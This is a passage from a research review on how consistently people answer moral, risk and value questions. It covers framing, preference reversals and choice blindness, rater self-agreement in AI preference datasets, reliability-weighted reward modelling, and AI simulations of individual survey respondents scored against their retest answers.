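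The same participants also chose between two responses to a disaster, such as a disease expected to kill 800 people. One response would save 200 for certain, and the other had a one-in-four chance of saving everyone. Among philosophers, 32% took the gamble when the options were described by how many people would be saved, and 79% did when the same options were described by how many would die. The figures for other academics were 43% and 83%.

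Some of this may be reasonable, because people could take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, and "600 people will die" to mean at least 600. That would make the certain option look better in the "saved" description. But as Schwitzgebel and Cushman point out, the wording should then have mattered as much in the second scenario as in the first, and people's choices in the second were closer to an even split.

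Not every finding held up. In the 2012 study, order also affected whether philosophers endorsed the doctrine of double effect, the principle that it is worse to harm someone as a means than as a side effect. Endorsement was 46% in one order and 62% in the other. In the larger study it was 59% and 62%, although only 66 philosophers took part under conditions close to the original. *Reliability of Moral Decision Making* tested two framings of the trolley dilemma on 1,040 people and found no significant difference between them. Joachim Horvath and Alex Wiegmann later tested ethicists for five well-known biases and found that they showed some of them, but did slightly better than laypeople in some cases. The effect of order on the switch case is well supported, but not every change of wording or order shifts moral judgements.

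These experiments compare groups of people who saw the cases in different orders, so they don't measure how often one person would change their answer. But they show that a human average may hold only for the order in which people saw the questions. If an AI system sees the switch case alone, its answer could differ from the human average by a full point simply because the people saw the pushing case first.

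### Choosing and pricing

Lichtenstein and Slovic's best-known experiments, published in 1971, used pairs of bets. In one pair, the safer bet had a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The riskier bet had a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Both were worth just under $4 on average.

Participants chose one bet from each pair and later priced each bet separately. Many chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one. In the first experiment, 127 of 173 people priced the riskier bet higher in every pair where they had chosen the safer one. The opposite reversal, choosing the riskier bet but pricing the safer one higher, was much less common.

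This imbalance is hard to explain as random error. If choices and prices were equally noisy measures of the same preference, about as many people would reverse in one direction as in the other. A common explanation is that people setting a price start from the amount they could win, here $16, and don't lower it enough to allow for the risk. When they choose, the chance of winning matters more.

The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected that people were careless because the bets were hypothetical or the stakes too low. In 1979 they ran the experiment with real payments, and the reversals were at least as common. Lichtenstein and Slovic also found them among gamblers in a Las Vegas casino.

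People can contradict themselves in this way and still have a high retest correlation. Someone who always chose the safer bet but always priced the riskier one higher would look perfectly reliable on both tasks. People's ratings of values may similarly conflict with their rankings or choices, and even changing the labels had a large effect on how people ranked Schwartz's ten values. If people rated each value separately and an AI system had to choose between values, some of the disagreement between them and the system might come from the difference in method.

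### Defending an answer one did not give

Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, used a magic trick to test how firmly people hold their moral opinions. They asked 160 people walking through a park in Sweden to rate 12 moral statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). Some participants rated general principles and others rated current issues, such as whether the government should be allowed to monitor e-mail to fight terrorism.

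The statements on the first page were printed on a lightly glued slip of paper. When participants turned the page over the back of the clipboard, the slip stuck there and exposed a new set of statements, some of which said the opposite of the originals. The ratings stayed on the page, so someone who had agreed that surveillance should be forbidden now appeared to have agreed that it should be permitted. The experimenter then asked participants to read out and explain three of their answers, two of which had been reversed.

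Participants noticed 41% of the reversals at the time and said afterwards that they had suspected a few more. 69% accepted at least one reversed answer. Three raters who didn't know the original answers read transcripts of the explanations. Counting only their unanimous judgements, 53% of participants had argued for the opposite of their original view at least once.

People were more likely to notice a reversal if their original rating was extreme, but they missed 31% of reversals even when they had chosen 1 or 9. Those who said they had strong moral opinions in general did no better than others. Politically active people noticed more reversals on current issues than on general principles.

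Ordinary wavering probably doesn't fully explain why Hall's participants accepted the reversals. When Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong repeated moral dilemmas after a week, only 14% of ratings crossed the midpoint, while Hall's participants accepted more than half of the reversals within minutes. The questions and people were different, but the gap is large. What participants saw on the page seems to have influenced what they thought their own view was.

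These participants may still have had a view before, but trusted the form more than their memory. The experimenter encouraged this by summing up each reversed answer with a question such as "so you do agree that...?" Hall and colleagues think the results may reflect a useful openness on issues where both sides have some merit, and they don't conclude that the original attitudes were unreal. A further test would be to ask the original questions again without showing people any earlier answers.

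Later work supports the idea that people use the form as evidence. In *Depolarizing American voters* (2020), researchers altered voters' answers to political questions. Participants corrected 12% of the changes in an experiment that used a paper survey and a magic trick, and 41% in another that used a computer. This may be because people know computers malfunction but have never seen a paper form change by itself. That explanation is uncertain because the experiments also differed in other ways, including the number of altered answers. In *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014) note that researchers have replicated the basic effect in various domains.

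These results also make people's explanations of their answers less informative. If someone can fluently defend surveillance minutes after opposing it, then giving a good argument for an answer doesn't show that the argument led to it.

### Telling people that a question will repeat

To find out whether people contradict themselves on purpose, Agranov and Ortoleva told 80 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, in advance that questions would repeat. The students chose between lotteries and received the winnings from one choice picked at random. One lottery was clearly better in six of the ten pairs, but neither was in the other four, the hard pairs. In one hard pair, the first lottery gave a 75% chance of $1.90 and a 25% chance of $3.85, and the second gave an even chance of $0.80 or $4.70.

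Participants first saw each pair three times, mixed in with the others, without being told it would repeat. Later, they saw seven of the pairs three times in a row and were told beforehand that these would repeat.

| Students who gave different answers | Repeats far apart | Announced repeats in a row |
|---|---|---|
| On at least one pair | 90% | 71% |
| On each hard pair | 39–51% | 33–48% |
| On each pair with a clearly better option | 0–6% | 0–6% |

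The bottom row shows that slips could explain little of this. If someone departs from their usual choice with probability s each time, their answer will vary at least once in three tries with probability 3s(1 − s). A figure of 6% implies that people slip about 2% of the time. For slips alone to explain the results on the hard pairs, people would have to slip 13 to 22% of the time.

Forgetting can't explain the answers to the announced repeats. The students took a median of seven seconds over a hard pair the first time and two seconds on each repeat, about as long as it takes to move the mouse, yet many still switched their answers. Coders agreed on how to classify the explanations of 52 students who had varied their answers, and 41 of those students said they had done it deliberately, most often to spread their risk. Six said they had changed their minds, and none mentioned a mistake. What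 happened in the Swedish park is a reason to treat these explanations with some caution, but they fit the students' behaviour.

Another experiment is closer to a question about values. In it, 57 students chose three times in a row between two ways of dividing money. One option gave $13 to each of three people, and the other gave $17 to the student, $27 to a second person and $1 to a third. The students knew the question would repeat, but 42% of them varied their answers.

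Manghi, Di Cagno and Coricelli (2025), in *Beyond Noise*, repeated the lottery experiment with 109 students in Rome and a different set of lotteries. Students varied their choices on 38% of hard pairs when the repeats were far apart and on 27% when they were in a row. Part of this drop would occur even if students didn't notice the repetition, because each pair appeared four times in the first phase and only three in the second. Someone who departs from their usual choice 10% of the time would vary on 34% of pairs over four tries and 27% over three. The replication confirms that people still contradict themselves when they can see the repetition. Unlike in the original study, students also often varied their choices on pairs classed as easy, doing so on 34% of them when the repeats were far apart and 20% when they were in a row.

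### Close calls or deliberate mixing

Agranov and Ortoleva argue that close calls can't explain their results, because the difference in value between two lotteries predicted little once they had accounted for whether the pair was hard. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues object that the lotteries' average payouts differed by at most 7.25 tokens in the hard pairs and by at least 15 in the easy ones. Classifying a pair as hard therefore already identified its lotteries as close in value, so the exact difference could add little to the prediction.

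In a new experiment, Alós-Ferrer's team asked 103 students in Zurich to choose between lotteries in 37 pairs, most of them with intermediate differences. The team repeated each pair four times at scattered points, and used 20 other pairs to estimate each student's attitude to risk. The closer two lotteries were in value to a student, the more often that student gave inconsistent answers.

For each pair of lotteries, the students then chose one of five urns. Each urn held four balls, and the number of balls for each lottery set its chance of being drawn. A student who wanted the first lottery three times in four could pick the urn with three balls for it. If students had chosen inconsistently because they wanted a mix, their choices over the four repeats should have matched the urns they picked. The researchers found that the match was too weak for this to explain the inconsistency.

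Two further experiments looked at why people choose to mix. Halving all the payouts, which brings the options closer in value, made people more willing to let a coin decide. When the coin toss cost money, people took it only 4.5% of the time, and 165 of 221 never did. In the Los Angeles experiment, where a toss cost one token (five cents), 29% of students had bought at least one.

Some people do seem to want to mix between options, though. In Agranov and Ortoleva's *Ranges of Randomization* (2023), most participants chose to mix in most questions, and over wide ranges of value, which is hard to explain if people mix only when they are nearly indifferent. Adeney ran an experiment to separate three explanations of why people mix, and found that random variation in choice accounted for most of the mixing, while a preference for mixing accounted for a small part.

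Deliberate mixing is therefore a good explanation only when people can see that a question is repeating. In Jenke and King's surveys, no respondent mentioned noticing the repeated question, so few can have planned to answer it differently. The kidney studies are less clear, because some participants saw the same pair up to 20 times and could have decided to give each patient a turn. But they took longer over choices that departed from their usual one, which is more consistent with finding the two patients hard to choose between than with planning to alternate.

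### How the explanations combine

According to the random utility formula, a cue changes people's answers most when the choice is a close call. Suppose the order of the questions adds 0.5 to the value of one answer for everyone. Someone who otherwise values both answers equally will give that answer 62% of the time instead of 50%. Someone who already favoured it by 4 units will only go from 98.2% to 98.9%.

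In survey experiments by Roger Tourangeau and colleagues, which Zaller and Feldman cite, earlier questions shifted answers by an average of 19 points among people who had mixed feelings about an issue and considered it very important. Other people's answers did not shift. Because the affected group cared about the issues, this is evidence against the idea that only people without a view are easily swayed.

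Different explanations also fit different people. In the Los Angeles experiment, 6% of students never varied their answers. Another 23% varied them only when the repeats were far apart, as one would expect if passing moods or noisy judgement were responsible. And 61% also varied them when they knew about the repeats, which suggests they were willing to give a mix of answers, though some may have reconsidered the options each time.

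No single measurement can identify the cause of a contradiction. If contradictions occur mostly on hard questions, slips are unlikely to be the main cause, but close calls, mixed considerations and deliberate mixing all remain possible. Response times can narrow these down, since a close call should take longer, while a slip or a planned switch can be quick. If a change in wording shifts most people's answers in the same direction, the wording is affecting what they think about or how they weigh it. A change of mind should last, and the earlier studies of moral dilemmas and the long panels suggest that most changes in people's answers don't.

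Reflection should reduce slips and bring more considerations to mind, but it didn't make answers more stable in the 1987 interviews or reduce order effects among philosophers. Perhaps people who reflect mostly look for reasons to support their first reaction. A minute or two may also be too short to resolve a real conflict between values.

### Faults and divided minds

Some contradictions are clearly mistakes. If one lottery pays at least as much as another whatever happens, nobody has a good reason to alternate between them. If two descriptions of a rescue plan mean the same thing, a person who accepts one and rejects the other has made a mistake, even if it isn't clear which answer is wrong. Misreading a question is also a mistake, and asking people to confirm their answers can catch some of these errors.

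Other misleading answers are more the researcher's fault. Someone who invents an opinion on the Metallic Metals Act, which does not exist, is responding to a misleading question. Researchers can reduce such answers by letting people say that they have no opinion. They can also let people say that they are torn, which a yes-or-no question does not allow.

For a 1981 book, the political scientist Jennifer Hochschild interviewed 28 Americans at length about equality. One of them, whom she calls Vincent Sartori, could not decide whether the government should guarantee everyone an income. He thought most rich people didn't deserve their money, but he was also angry at people who claimed welfare and refused to work. If a survey made him choose, he might well say yes one month and no the next, and neither answer would be a mistake. An AI system that gave each answer an even chance would describe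 him better than one that confidently predicted a yes, even if he said yes that day.

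## Agreement between and within people who rate AI output

Developers train and test AI models on large numbers of human judgements, many of them forced choices like the one that troubled Sartori. Raters typically read a question and either pick the better of two replies from a model or score a single reply on a scale. When people rate the same material again days or weeks later, about a quarter to a third of their labels or choices change.

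In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual training method, developers use raters' choices between replies to build a reward model, a program that gives any reply a score, and then adjust the language model so that its replies get high scores. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes the standard way to build a reward model, which uses the random utility formula but gives each reply one score for everybody. If raters choose one reply over another 75% of the time, the formula scores that reply 1.1 points higher, whether three-quarters of people always choose it or everyone chooses it three times in four.

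### Severity, taste and occasion

Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, in their book *Noise* (2021), split the variation between people's judgements into three parts. Level noise is the difference in how harsh people are overall. Stable pattern noise is the lasting difference in which cases they judge harshly. Occasion noise is the variation in one person's judgement of the same case from one occasion to the next. The variances of the three parts add up to the total variance.

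For example, Ana and Ben might each rate the harmfulness of two replies twice, from 0 to 100.

| | Ana, first | Ana, second | Ben, first | Ben, second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply 1 | 59 | 51 | 21 | 29 | 40 |
| Reply 2 | 71 | 79 | 69 | 61 | 70 |

Ana's ratings average 65 and Ben's 45, so each is 10 points from the overall average of 55, and the level variance is 10² = 100. If Ana and Ben differed only in severity, Ana would average 50 on the first reply and 80 on the second. She averages 55 and 75, which is 5 points higher than expected on the first and 5 lower on the second. Ben's averages differ from his expected ones by 5 points in the opposite directions, so the pattern variance is 5² = 25. Each rating is 4 points from that person's own average for the reply, so the occasion variance is 4² = 16. The three variances add up to 141, and occasion noise makes up 11% of that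 total.

If Ana and Ben had rated each reply only once, nobody could have told how much of their disagreement came from lasting differences in taste and how much from passing variation in each person's ratings. Most rating datasets have this limitation.

Annotators can differ widely in severity. *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026) reports that a new annotator marked 66.7% of items as stigmatising, while two experienced colleagues marked 30.0% and 24.7%. Even if all three had ranked the items identically, the new annotator would have disagreed with the first colleague on at least 36.7% of items and with the second on at least 42%. Exact agreement was 0.39 in that round, down from 0.62 among three experienced annotators in the previous round.

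Asking people to choose between two replies removes the effect of severity, because a harsh rater is harsh on both, but it doesn't remove the other two kinds of variation. It also doesn't record how strongly people prefer one reply, which is one reason Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) used a slider in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. They acknowledge that a slider is more mentally demanding, which adds some noise within each person's scores, and that the scores are harder to compare between people.

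### The same kappa from steady and unsteady raters

Researchers usually report only how much different raters agree, which is hard to interpret without knowing how much each rater agrees with themselves. Suppose two groups label replies as harmful or harmless, and half of all labels are "harmful". In the first group, people always repeat their own labels, but any two of them differ on a quarter of the replies. In the second, everyone leans toward the same label for each reply but gives it only about 85% of the time, so any two of them also differ on about a quarter of the replies.

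| | Steady people who differ | Unsteady people who share a view |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between two people | 75% | 75% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| One person's agreement with themselves | 100% | 75% |
| Best possible accuracy for one person's labels | 100% | 85% |

A developer can find the shared view in the second group by averaging many raters' answers. In the first group, averaging only shows which camp is larger, and a model trained on the majority label will be wrong for everyone in the smaller camp whenever the two camps disagree.

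Comparing how often people agree with each other and with themselves shows how much of their disagreement is lasting. If a person's two labels are independent, the rate at which people disagree with each other equals the rate at which they disagree with themselves plus a term for stable differences between people. That term is the full 25% in the first group and zero in the second.

### Labelling the same items again

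Few researchers ask annotators to label the same items twice. For *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025) searched more than 80,000 papers in computational linguistics and found 56 that reported how far annotators agreed with themselves. More than half of these were about machine translation. But *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) points out that low self-agreement reduces both agreement between annotators and their accuracy against a known standard.

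Abercrombie's team then had 16 American crowdworkers label the same items twice, two weeks apart. The team took 50 items from each of four datasets, choosing ones that the original annotators had disagreed about. Two of the tasks were to judge whether a text was offensive and whether its sentiment was positive, negative or objective. The other two were linguistic, and asked whether one sentence follows from another (entailment) and whether a word refers to something (anaphora). The last column below shows people's disagreement with themselves divided by their disagreement with each other.

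| Task | Agreement between people | Agreement with self | Self-disagreement as share of disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive language | 68.3% | 74.4% | 81% |
| Sentiment | 63.6% | 69.2% | 85% |
| Entailment | 58.6% | 72.6% | 66% |
| Anaphora | 76.2% | 80.5% | 82% |
| Overall | 66.7% | 74.2% | 77% |

So people's inconsistency with their own labels from two weeks earlier could account for about three-quarters of the apparent disagreement between people. The sample was small, the items were unusually contentious, and a few people may have really changed their minds. If some people remembered their first labels, the true share would be higher. Still, on these items, most disagreement about what is offensive doesn't seem to come from lasting differences in values.

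Abercrombie and colleagues hoped to use the two agreement rates to diagnose individual items. An item should be subjective if people agree with themselves but not with each other, and ambiguous or difficult if they do neither. To test this, two experts sorted the items into subjective, ambiguous and straightforward. Agreement between the experts was low, with kappas from 0.02 to 0.47 depending on the task, and their final labels did not explain the agreement rates. *Consistency is Key* also found no support for the common belief that social tasks are more subjective than linguistic ones. The largest gap between the two agreement rates was for entailment, which people usually consider objective.

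People's choices between AI replies are about as unstable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people compared two replies to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT, one written with access to personal information about them and one without. Ten of them judged 75 pairs again three days later. They preferred the same reply 68.0% of the time overall, 73.9% when they had first called it much better, and 58.6% when they had first called it slightly better. Not every mismatch was a reversal, because answering "about the same" also counted as a mismatch. The lower agreement for slight preferences fits the idea that close calls are less stable, but with only ten people the difference could be chance.

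The researchers then tested their reward model only on strong preferences, and it predicted 72.8% of them. People had repeated only 73.9% of their own strong preferences. The comparison is loose, because the model had to pick a side and so could not lose points to a tie. Leaving out slight preferences makes the test clearer, but we can learn little from it about cases where people are nearly indifferent.

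### Recognising a value and judging an act

People can agree that a text expresses a value without agreeing on whether the value is a good guide. Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026), in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, asked two annotators which of Schwartz's ten values appeared in a text, and whether the text encouraged, discouraged or just discussed each one. Kappa was 0.75 for whether a value was present and 0.81 when the text's stance was included. Kappa between an AI judge and human annotators was about 0.62. These figures are high for work with language and show that the two annotators understood Schwartz's definitions similarly, but they don't measure whether the annotators would give the same advice.

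How much people agree about right and wrong depends on the cases. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) had three people judge each of 500 short moral scenarios from an existing benchmark. The annotators agreed on 88.1% of verdicts, with a kappa of 0.755, about the same as for detecting values, but the researchers had kept only clear, simply worded scenarios.

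Annotators agreed much less on the reasons. When they judged an ordinary act wrong, they could select one or more of ten principles, such as harm, honesty or keeping promises. The average overlap between two people's selections, measured as the number of principles both chose divided by the number at least one chose, was 0.42. For judgements about whether an excuse released someone from a duty, it was 0.265. A model trained only on the verdicts would learn little about these differences, which could matter in a new case where one principle applies and another does not.

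Other figures are low because the researchers chose cases that divide people. For *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to rate the harmfulness of 150 requests to an AI system, from 0 to 100. A language model had written versions of each request at 11 levels of harm, and the researchers aimed to take 84% of the final set from the middle five. Ratings varied more for requests of middling to high harm. Li and colleagues argue that this disagreement isn't simply noise, because it varies with people's characteristics. For example, people who had experienced more toxicity online gave higher ratings. The characteristics explained only 2.3% of the variance in ratings, or 6.9% when the researchers included interactions between them. Most of the variance was between requests, which these characteristics could not explain. But each person rated each request only once, so we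 can't tell from the data how much of the remaining disagreement would last if they rated the requests again.

Kappa is also low when one label is rare. *Tackling Hate Speech in Low-resource Languages with Context Experts* (2023) gives an extreme example in which two annotators agree on 99 of 100 posts, but their kappa is zero because one of them misses the only hateful post.

### Whether ratings express preferences at all

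Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers have spent years refining how they combine ratings without checking whether the ratings express preferences. They suggest that some ratings are non-attitudes and that others are preferences raters construct from whatever the wording brings to mind. Combining more of these ratings won't reveal views that the raters didn't hold.

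Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistency in two public datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms. For PRISM, Kirk's team had 1,500 people from 75 countries talk to 21 language models and score the replies on a slider from "terrible" to "perfect". The slider recorded a number from 1 to 100, which the raters did not see. Ghafouri's team used a program that measures similarity of meaning to find pairs of closely matching items rated by the same person. They called a pair inconsistent if the two scores were at least 15 points apart.

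| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| Similar pairs | 683 | 673 |
| Inconsistent pairs | 136 (19.9%) | 240 (35.7%) |
| Average difference in score | 23.7 | 16.3 |

In PRISM, 44 of the inconsistent pairs had exactly the same prompt, reply and model. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 as non-attitudes, because they couldn't think of a preference that would explain the difference. They classified 14 as constructed preferences, including one person's scores of 87 and 54 for a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model. Such a reply might seem balanced at one moment and evasive at another. Four looked like confusion about the task, and one like a real but unsettled view.

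PluriHarms has no repeated prompts, so the researchers compared seven pairs of similar ones. They judged three pairs to be equivalent requests in different words. On these, a person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points 16.7% of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

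Finally, Ghafouri and colleagues examined whether inconsistent raters affect the verdicts a developer would use. They measured how much each person's ratings varied among prompts on the same theme, compared with randomly chosen prompts. The half of raters with lower scores on this measure rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful than the other half. They report that removing the less consistent raters flips the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

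### How well the evidence holds up

The researchers selected the 44 identical cases for having gaps of at least 15 points, so the 57% that look like non-attitudes can't show how common non-attitudes are in ratings generally. The cases also provide little evidence about values, because 26 of them involved greetings, thanks or factual questions and only four involved clearly value-laden content.

Some of these repeated ratings may have been given at the same time. After the first turn of a PRISM conversation, participants saw two replies from the same model side by side, and the model sometimes produces the same text twice. One example, a reply that thanks the user and mentions tips on investing money, is unlikely to have appeared word for word in two conversations. Someone who sees two identical replies may wonder how they are meant to differ, or rate only one. Four of the nine published PRISM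 examples include a score of exactly 50, although participants couldn't see the numbers. If the slider started in the middle, some participants may not have moved it.

The overall inconsistency rate for PRISM is also uncertain. Ghafouri and colleagues report that 19.9% of 683 pairs were inconsistent in their main analysis, but 54.9% of 43,933 were in a robustness check with the same similarity threshold. They don't explain the difference. The larger pool probably matches prompts without requiring similar replies. If so, it would include good and bad answers to the same question, which people should score differently.

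For PluriHarms, the 35.7% includes four pairs that the researchers considered different in harm. One prompt asks about gaining the trust of children under 12 online and another about teenagers of 14 to 16, so a gap of 15 points between them may be good judgement. The equivalent pairs are a fairer test, but even the reactor prompts may not have seemed equivalent. Their average ratings were 79.6 and 64.7, so people as a group found ignoring alarms to raise reactivity rapidly more harmful than maximising power output. The best evidence comes from two requests about finding weaknesses in software. Their averages were almost equal, at 48.2 and 49.3, yet 22% of people rated them more than 30 points apart. Without a retest, we can't tell whether these people would have made the same distinction a week later.

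A deeper problem is that the measure behind the 18.6% shows how much a person's ratings vary across different prompts on one theme, not across repeated answers to the same prompt. Li's team deliberately varied how harmful the prompts were, so a rater who carefully distinguishes mild requests from dangerous ones can look inconsistent.

Strict raters also have less room to vary, and dividing by each person's overall spread, as Ghafouri and colleagues do, doesn't fully correct for this. Suppose a typical rater would give five prompts on a dangerous theme 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90, and five other prompts 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50. A strict rater scores each prompt 40 points higher and a lenient one 40 points lower, within the scale's limits of 0 and 100. The strict rater gives the dangerous prompts 90, 100, 100, 100 and 100, while the lenient one gives them 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50. Their inconsistency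 ratios are 0.06 and 0.74, even though they rank the prompts in the same order, apart from ties at the ends of the scale, and could both repeat every rating exactly. An effect like this could produce much of the link between inconsistency and leniency.

The effects also look smaller than the headline figures suggest. The 13.2-point gap is between the two halves of the raters, so removing one half would move the overall average by only about 6.6 points. In the detailed results, 17 prompts changed verdict when only the more consistent half voted, and 11 when only the less consistent half did. These add up to 28 of 150, or 18.7%, which is probably the source of the 18.6% figure. Removing the less consistent raters would then flip only 17 verdicts, or 11%. That share would probably be lower for ordinary requests, because many PluriHarms prompts are borderline and a small change in the panel can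 flip their verdicts. There was also no comparison with removing half of the raters at random.

Ghafouri and colleagues anticipate the objection that existing statistical models can handle noisy raters by estimating how noisy each person is. Their first answer is that these models don't distinguish raters who have no view from raters who construct a preference when asked. A rating from someone with no view carries no information, while a constructed preference carries some as long as the wording stays the same. Their second answer is that ordinary noise models assume errors in both directions, whereas inconsistent raters are systematically lenient. The first answer is good, but the second depends on the doubtful measure.

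The other objection is that the raters weren't paying attention. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistency persists among people who pass attention checks, and that it varies with wording and content. Demographic and psychological traits also barely predicted it, so it isn't confined to an identifiable group. But someone can pass a check and still be careless when rating "Hello", where the score makes no difference to anyone. The variation with content is also weak evidence, because the researchers used the type of content when deciding which cases were non-attitudes. They acknowledge that their labels are interpretations and that they can't observe what raters were thinking.

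Their recommendation to repeat some items doesn't depend on these numbers. The two-week relabelling study supports it better, because the same people judged the same items on two known occasions.

### Giving some raters more weight

Developers can use estimates of reliability to give some raters more influence than others. *Efficient Annotator Reliability Assessment with EffiARA* (2025) describes software that combines the two kinds of agreement, in essence as

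reliability = α × agreement with self + (1 − α) × average agreement with others

where the developer chooses α between 0 and 1.

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) estimates reliability without repeated items. The method assumes that each pair of replies has one true verdict, which may be a tie. The algorithm starts with initial estimates of the true verdicts and uses them to estimate how often each rater gives each answer when a given verdict is true. It then uses those rates to revise the estimated verdicts, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle. A rater's reliability is their average chance of giving the inferred true verdict.

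Pairs on which reliable raters agree then count for more in training. If p is the reliability-weighted share of votes for one reply, leaving out ties, the agreement score is

s = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

and the training weight is (tanh(s/λ) + 1)/2, where λ controls how sharply the weight rises. With five equally reliable raters, a unanimous vote has s = 1 and a three-to-two vote has s = 0.03. If λ is 1, their weights are 0.88 and 0.51. The weight never falls below 0.5, so the method turns down contested pairs but doesn't silence them. Huang and colleagues report better results than with standard training.

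The risk to minorities comes from how the method estimates reliability. Suppose three of five raters always prefer frank replies, two always prefer cautious ones, and this preference decides their choice on half of the pairs. The algorithm will usually infer that the majority's choice is the true one and count the other two raters as wrong on those pairs. Their votes will then lose influence, even on other questions, although they would give the same answers if asked again. Huang and colleagues say that the inferred verdict is a statistical summary and isn't meant to force one correct answer, but training still pushes the model towards it.

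The method also reduces the influence of undecided people. It drops pairs for which it infers a tie, and it ignores tie votes when measuring agreement. If two raters choose the same reply and three call the pair a tie, but the method still infers a preference, the pair counts as unanimous and gets the highest weight. The model then learns a firm preference even though most of the raters had none.

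Weighting raters by self-agreement treats steady dissenters better but still gives less weight to people who are torn. It also gives high weight to anyone who marks everything as harmless, since they never contradict themselves. On the theme-based measure that Ghafouri and colleagues used, removing inconsistent raters would mostly remove lenient ones, so a safety filter trained on the remaining ratings would refuse more requests.

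Self-agreement is also hard to measure for one person. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest giving each rater at least 15 to 20 repeated items. With 20 repeats, an agreement rate of 75% has a margin of error of about 19 points. That is precise enough to identify someone answering at random, but not to rank ordinary raters. The repeats are more useful when pooled across many raters, because they can show which kinds of item people answer inconsistently. Developers could then reword those items, let people say they are undecided, or train the model to predict split answers.

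## AI simulations of individuals scored against the person's own second answers

Researchers also use AI models to predict how a particular person will answer a questionnaire. They give a language model information about the person, such as their age and political party or the transcript of a long interview, and ask it to answer as that person would. If the person answers the same questions again a few weeks later, the researchers can compare how often the model was right with how often the person gave the same answer twice.

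On survey questions about attitudes and everyday facts, the best simulations now come fairly close to people's own retest agreement. But much of their score comes from questions that most people answer the same way. On some other kinds of question, simulations have done worse than a prediction that ignores the person.

### Interviews with 1,052 Americans

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024, revised November 2026) reports the most detailed test. In the summer of 2024, 1,052 American adults each talked to an AI interviewer for about two hours. The interviewer followed a script from the American Voices Project, an interview study of the US population, covering the person's life story, family, work, politics, health and money. It also asked each person about 80 follow-up questions of its own. Participants then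 answered the core questions of the General Social Survey, filled in a personality questionnaire and played five games for real money. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

The researchers gave Claude Opus 5.5, a language model made by Anthropic, one of five kinds of information about each person: basic demographics (age, gender, race, ideology and party), a paragraph of self-description, the interview, the person's survey answers, or the interview and survey answers together. They always withheld the answer the model had to predict. They also dropped 27 survey questions that were nearly the same as interview questions, such as whether the person was married, and scored the remaining 150. A prediction counted as correct only if it exactly matched the person's first answer.

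They also fine-tuned a smaller open-weight model, Qwen3.5-27B, on other participants' interviews and answers, including their answers to the questions it would be tested on.

| Prediction based on | Correct | Divided by retest agreement | Distance covered from modal baseline to retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer (modal baseline) | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Self-description | 59.7% | 75% | 2% |
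| Demographics | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Survey answers | 69.3% | 87% | 50% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| Interview and survey answers, fine-tuned model | 75.2% | 95% | 79% |
| The person's own second answers | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

Giving a model the person's demographics made it only about one percentage point more accurate than always guessing the most common answer. Demographics added little even after fine-tuning, when a model given nothing else was right 62.2% of the time. Interviews and survey answers helped much more. Removing a random 80% of each interview transcript lowered accuracy only from 69.4% to 67.1%.

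### What normalised accuracy hides

The third column of the table shows normalised accuracy, which is a model's accuracy divided by people's own retest agreement. People don't always give the same answer twice, so a model can't be expected to match their answers perfectly. The 2024 version of the paper reported 85% with an older model, GPT-4o, but that figure is now out of date.

For the simulation that used both interview and survey answers, normalised accuracy is 72.8/79.5, or 92%. That is less impressive than it sounds, because the modal baseline gets 75% without any information about the person, and random guessing, which is right 35% of the time, gets 44%. Dividing by people's own retest agreement makes that agreement the top of the scale but leaves the bottom at zero, well below what random guessing gets.

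It is more informative to measure how far the simulation gets from the modal baseline to the retest figure:

(72.8 − 59.3) / (79.5 − 59.3) = 0.67

This rescaling corrects for the modal baseline much as kappa corrects for chance agreement. The demographic simulation's score falls from 76% to 5%, which much better reflects how little information it has about individuals. A score of 100% means predicting as well as the person's own earlier answers do, so a perfect predictor could score higher.

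Even 67% is probably a little too high. The model was given survey answers from the same session as the answers it predicted, so a mood or a way of reading the scales that affected the whole session would have made its predictions more accurate. People's first answers don't have this advantage in predicting their second ones. When Park and colleagues scored the predictions against the second answers instead, accuracy fell from 72.8% to 70.7% for the simulation with both sources, but only from 60.4% to 60.3% for the demographic one. If the modal baseline also stayed about the same, the simulation with both sources covers roughly 56% of the distance.

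On the other hand, the retest figure is a demanding standard. For 108 of 131 questions, the correlation between answers given two weeks apart was higher than the reliability Hout and Hastings estimated from the survey's long panels. Some participants may have remembered their first answers. The study also included only the 1,052 people (72%) who came back for the second session, and they may be more consistent than those who didn't.

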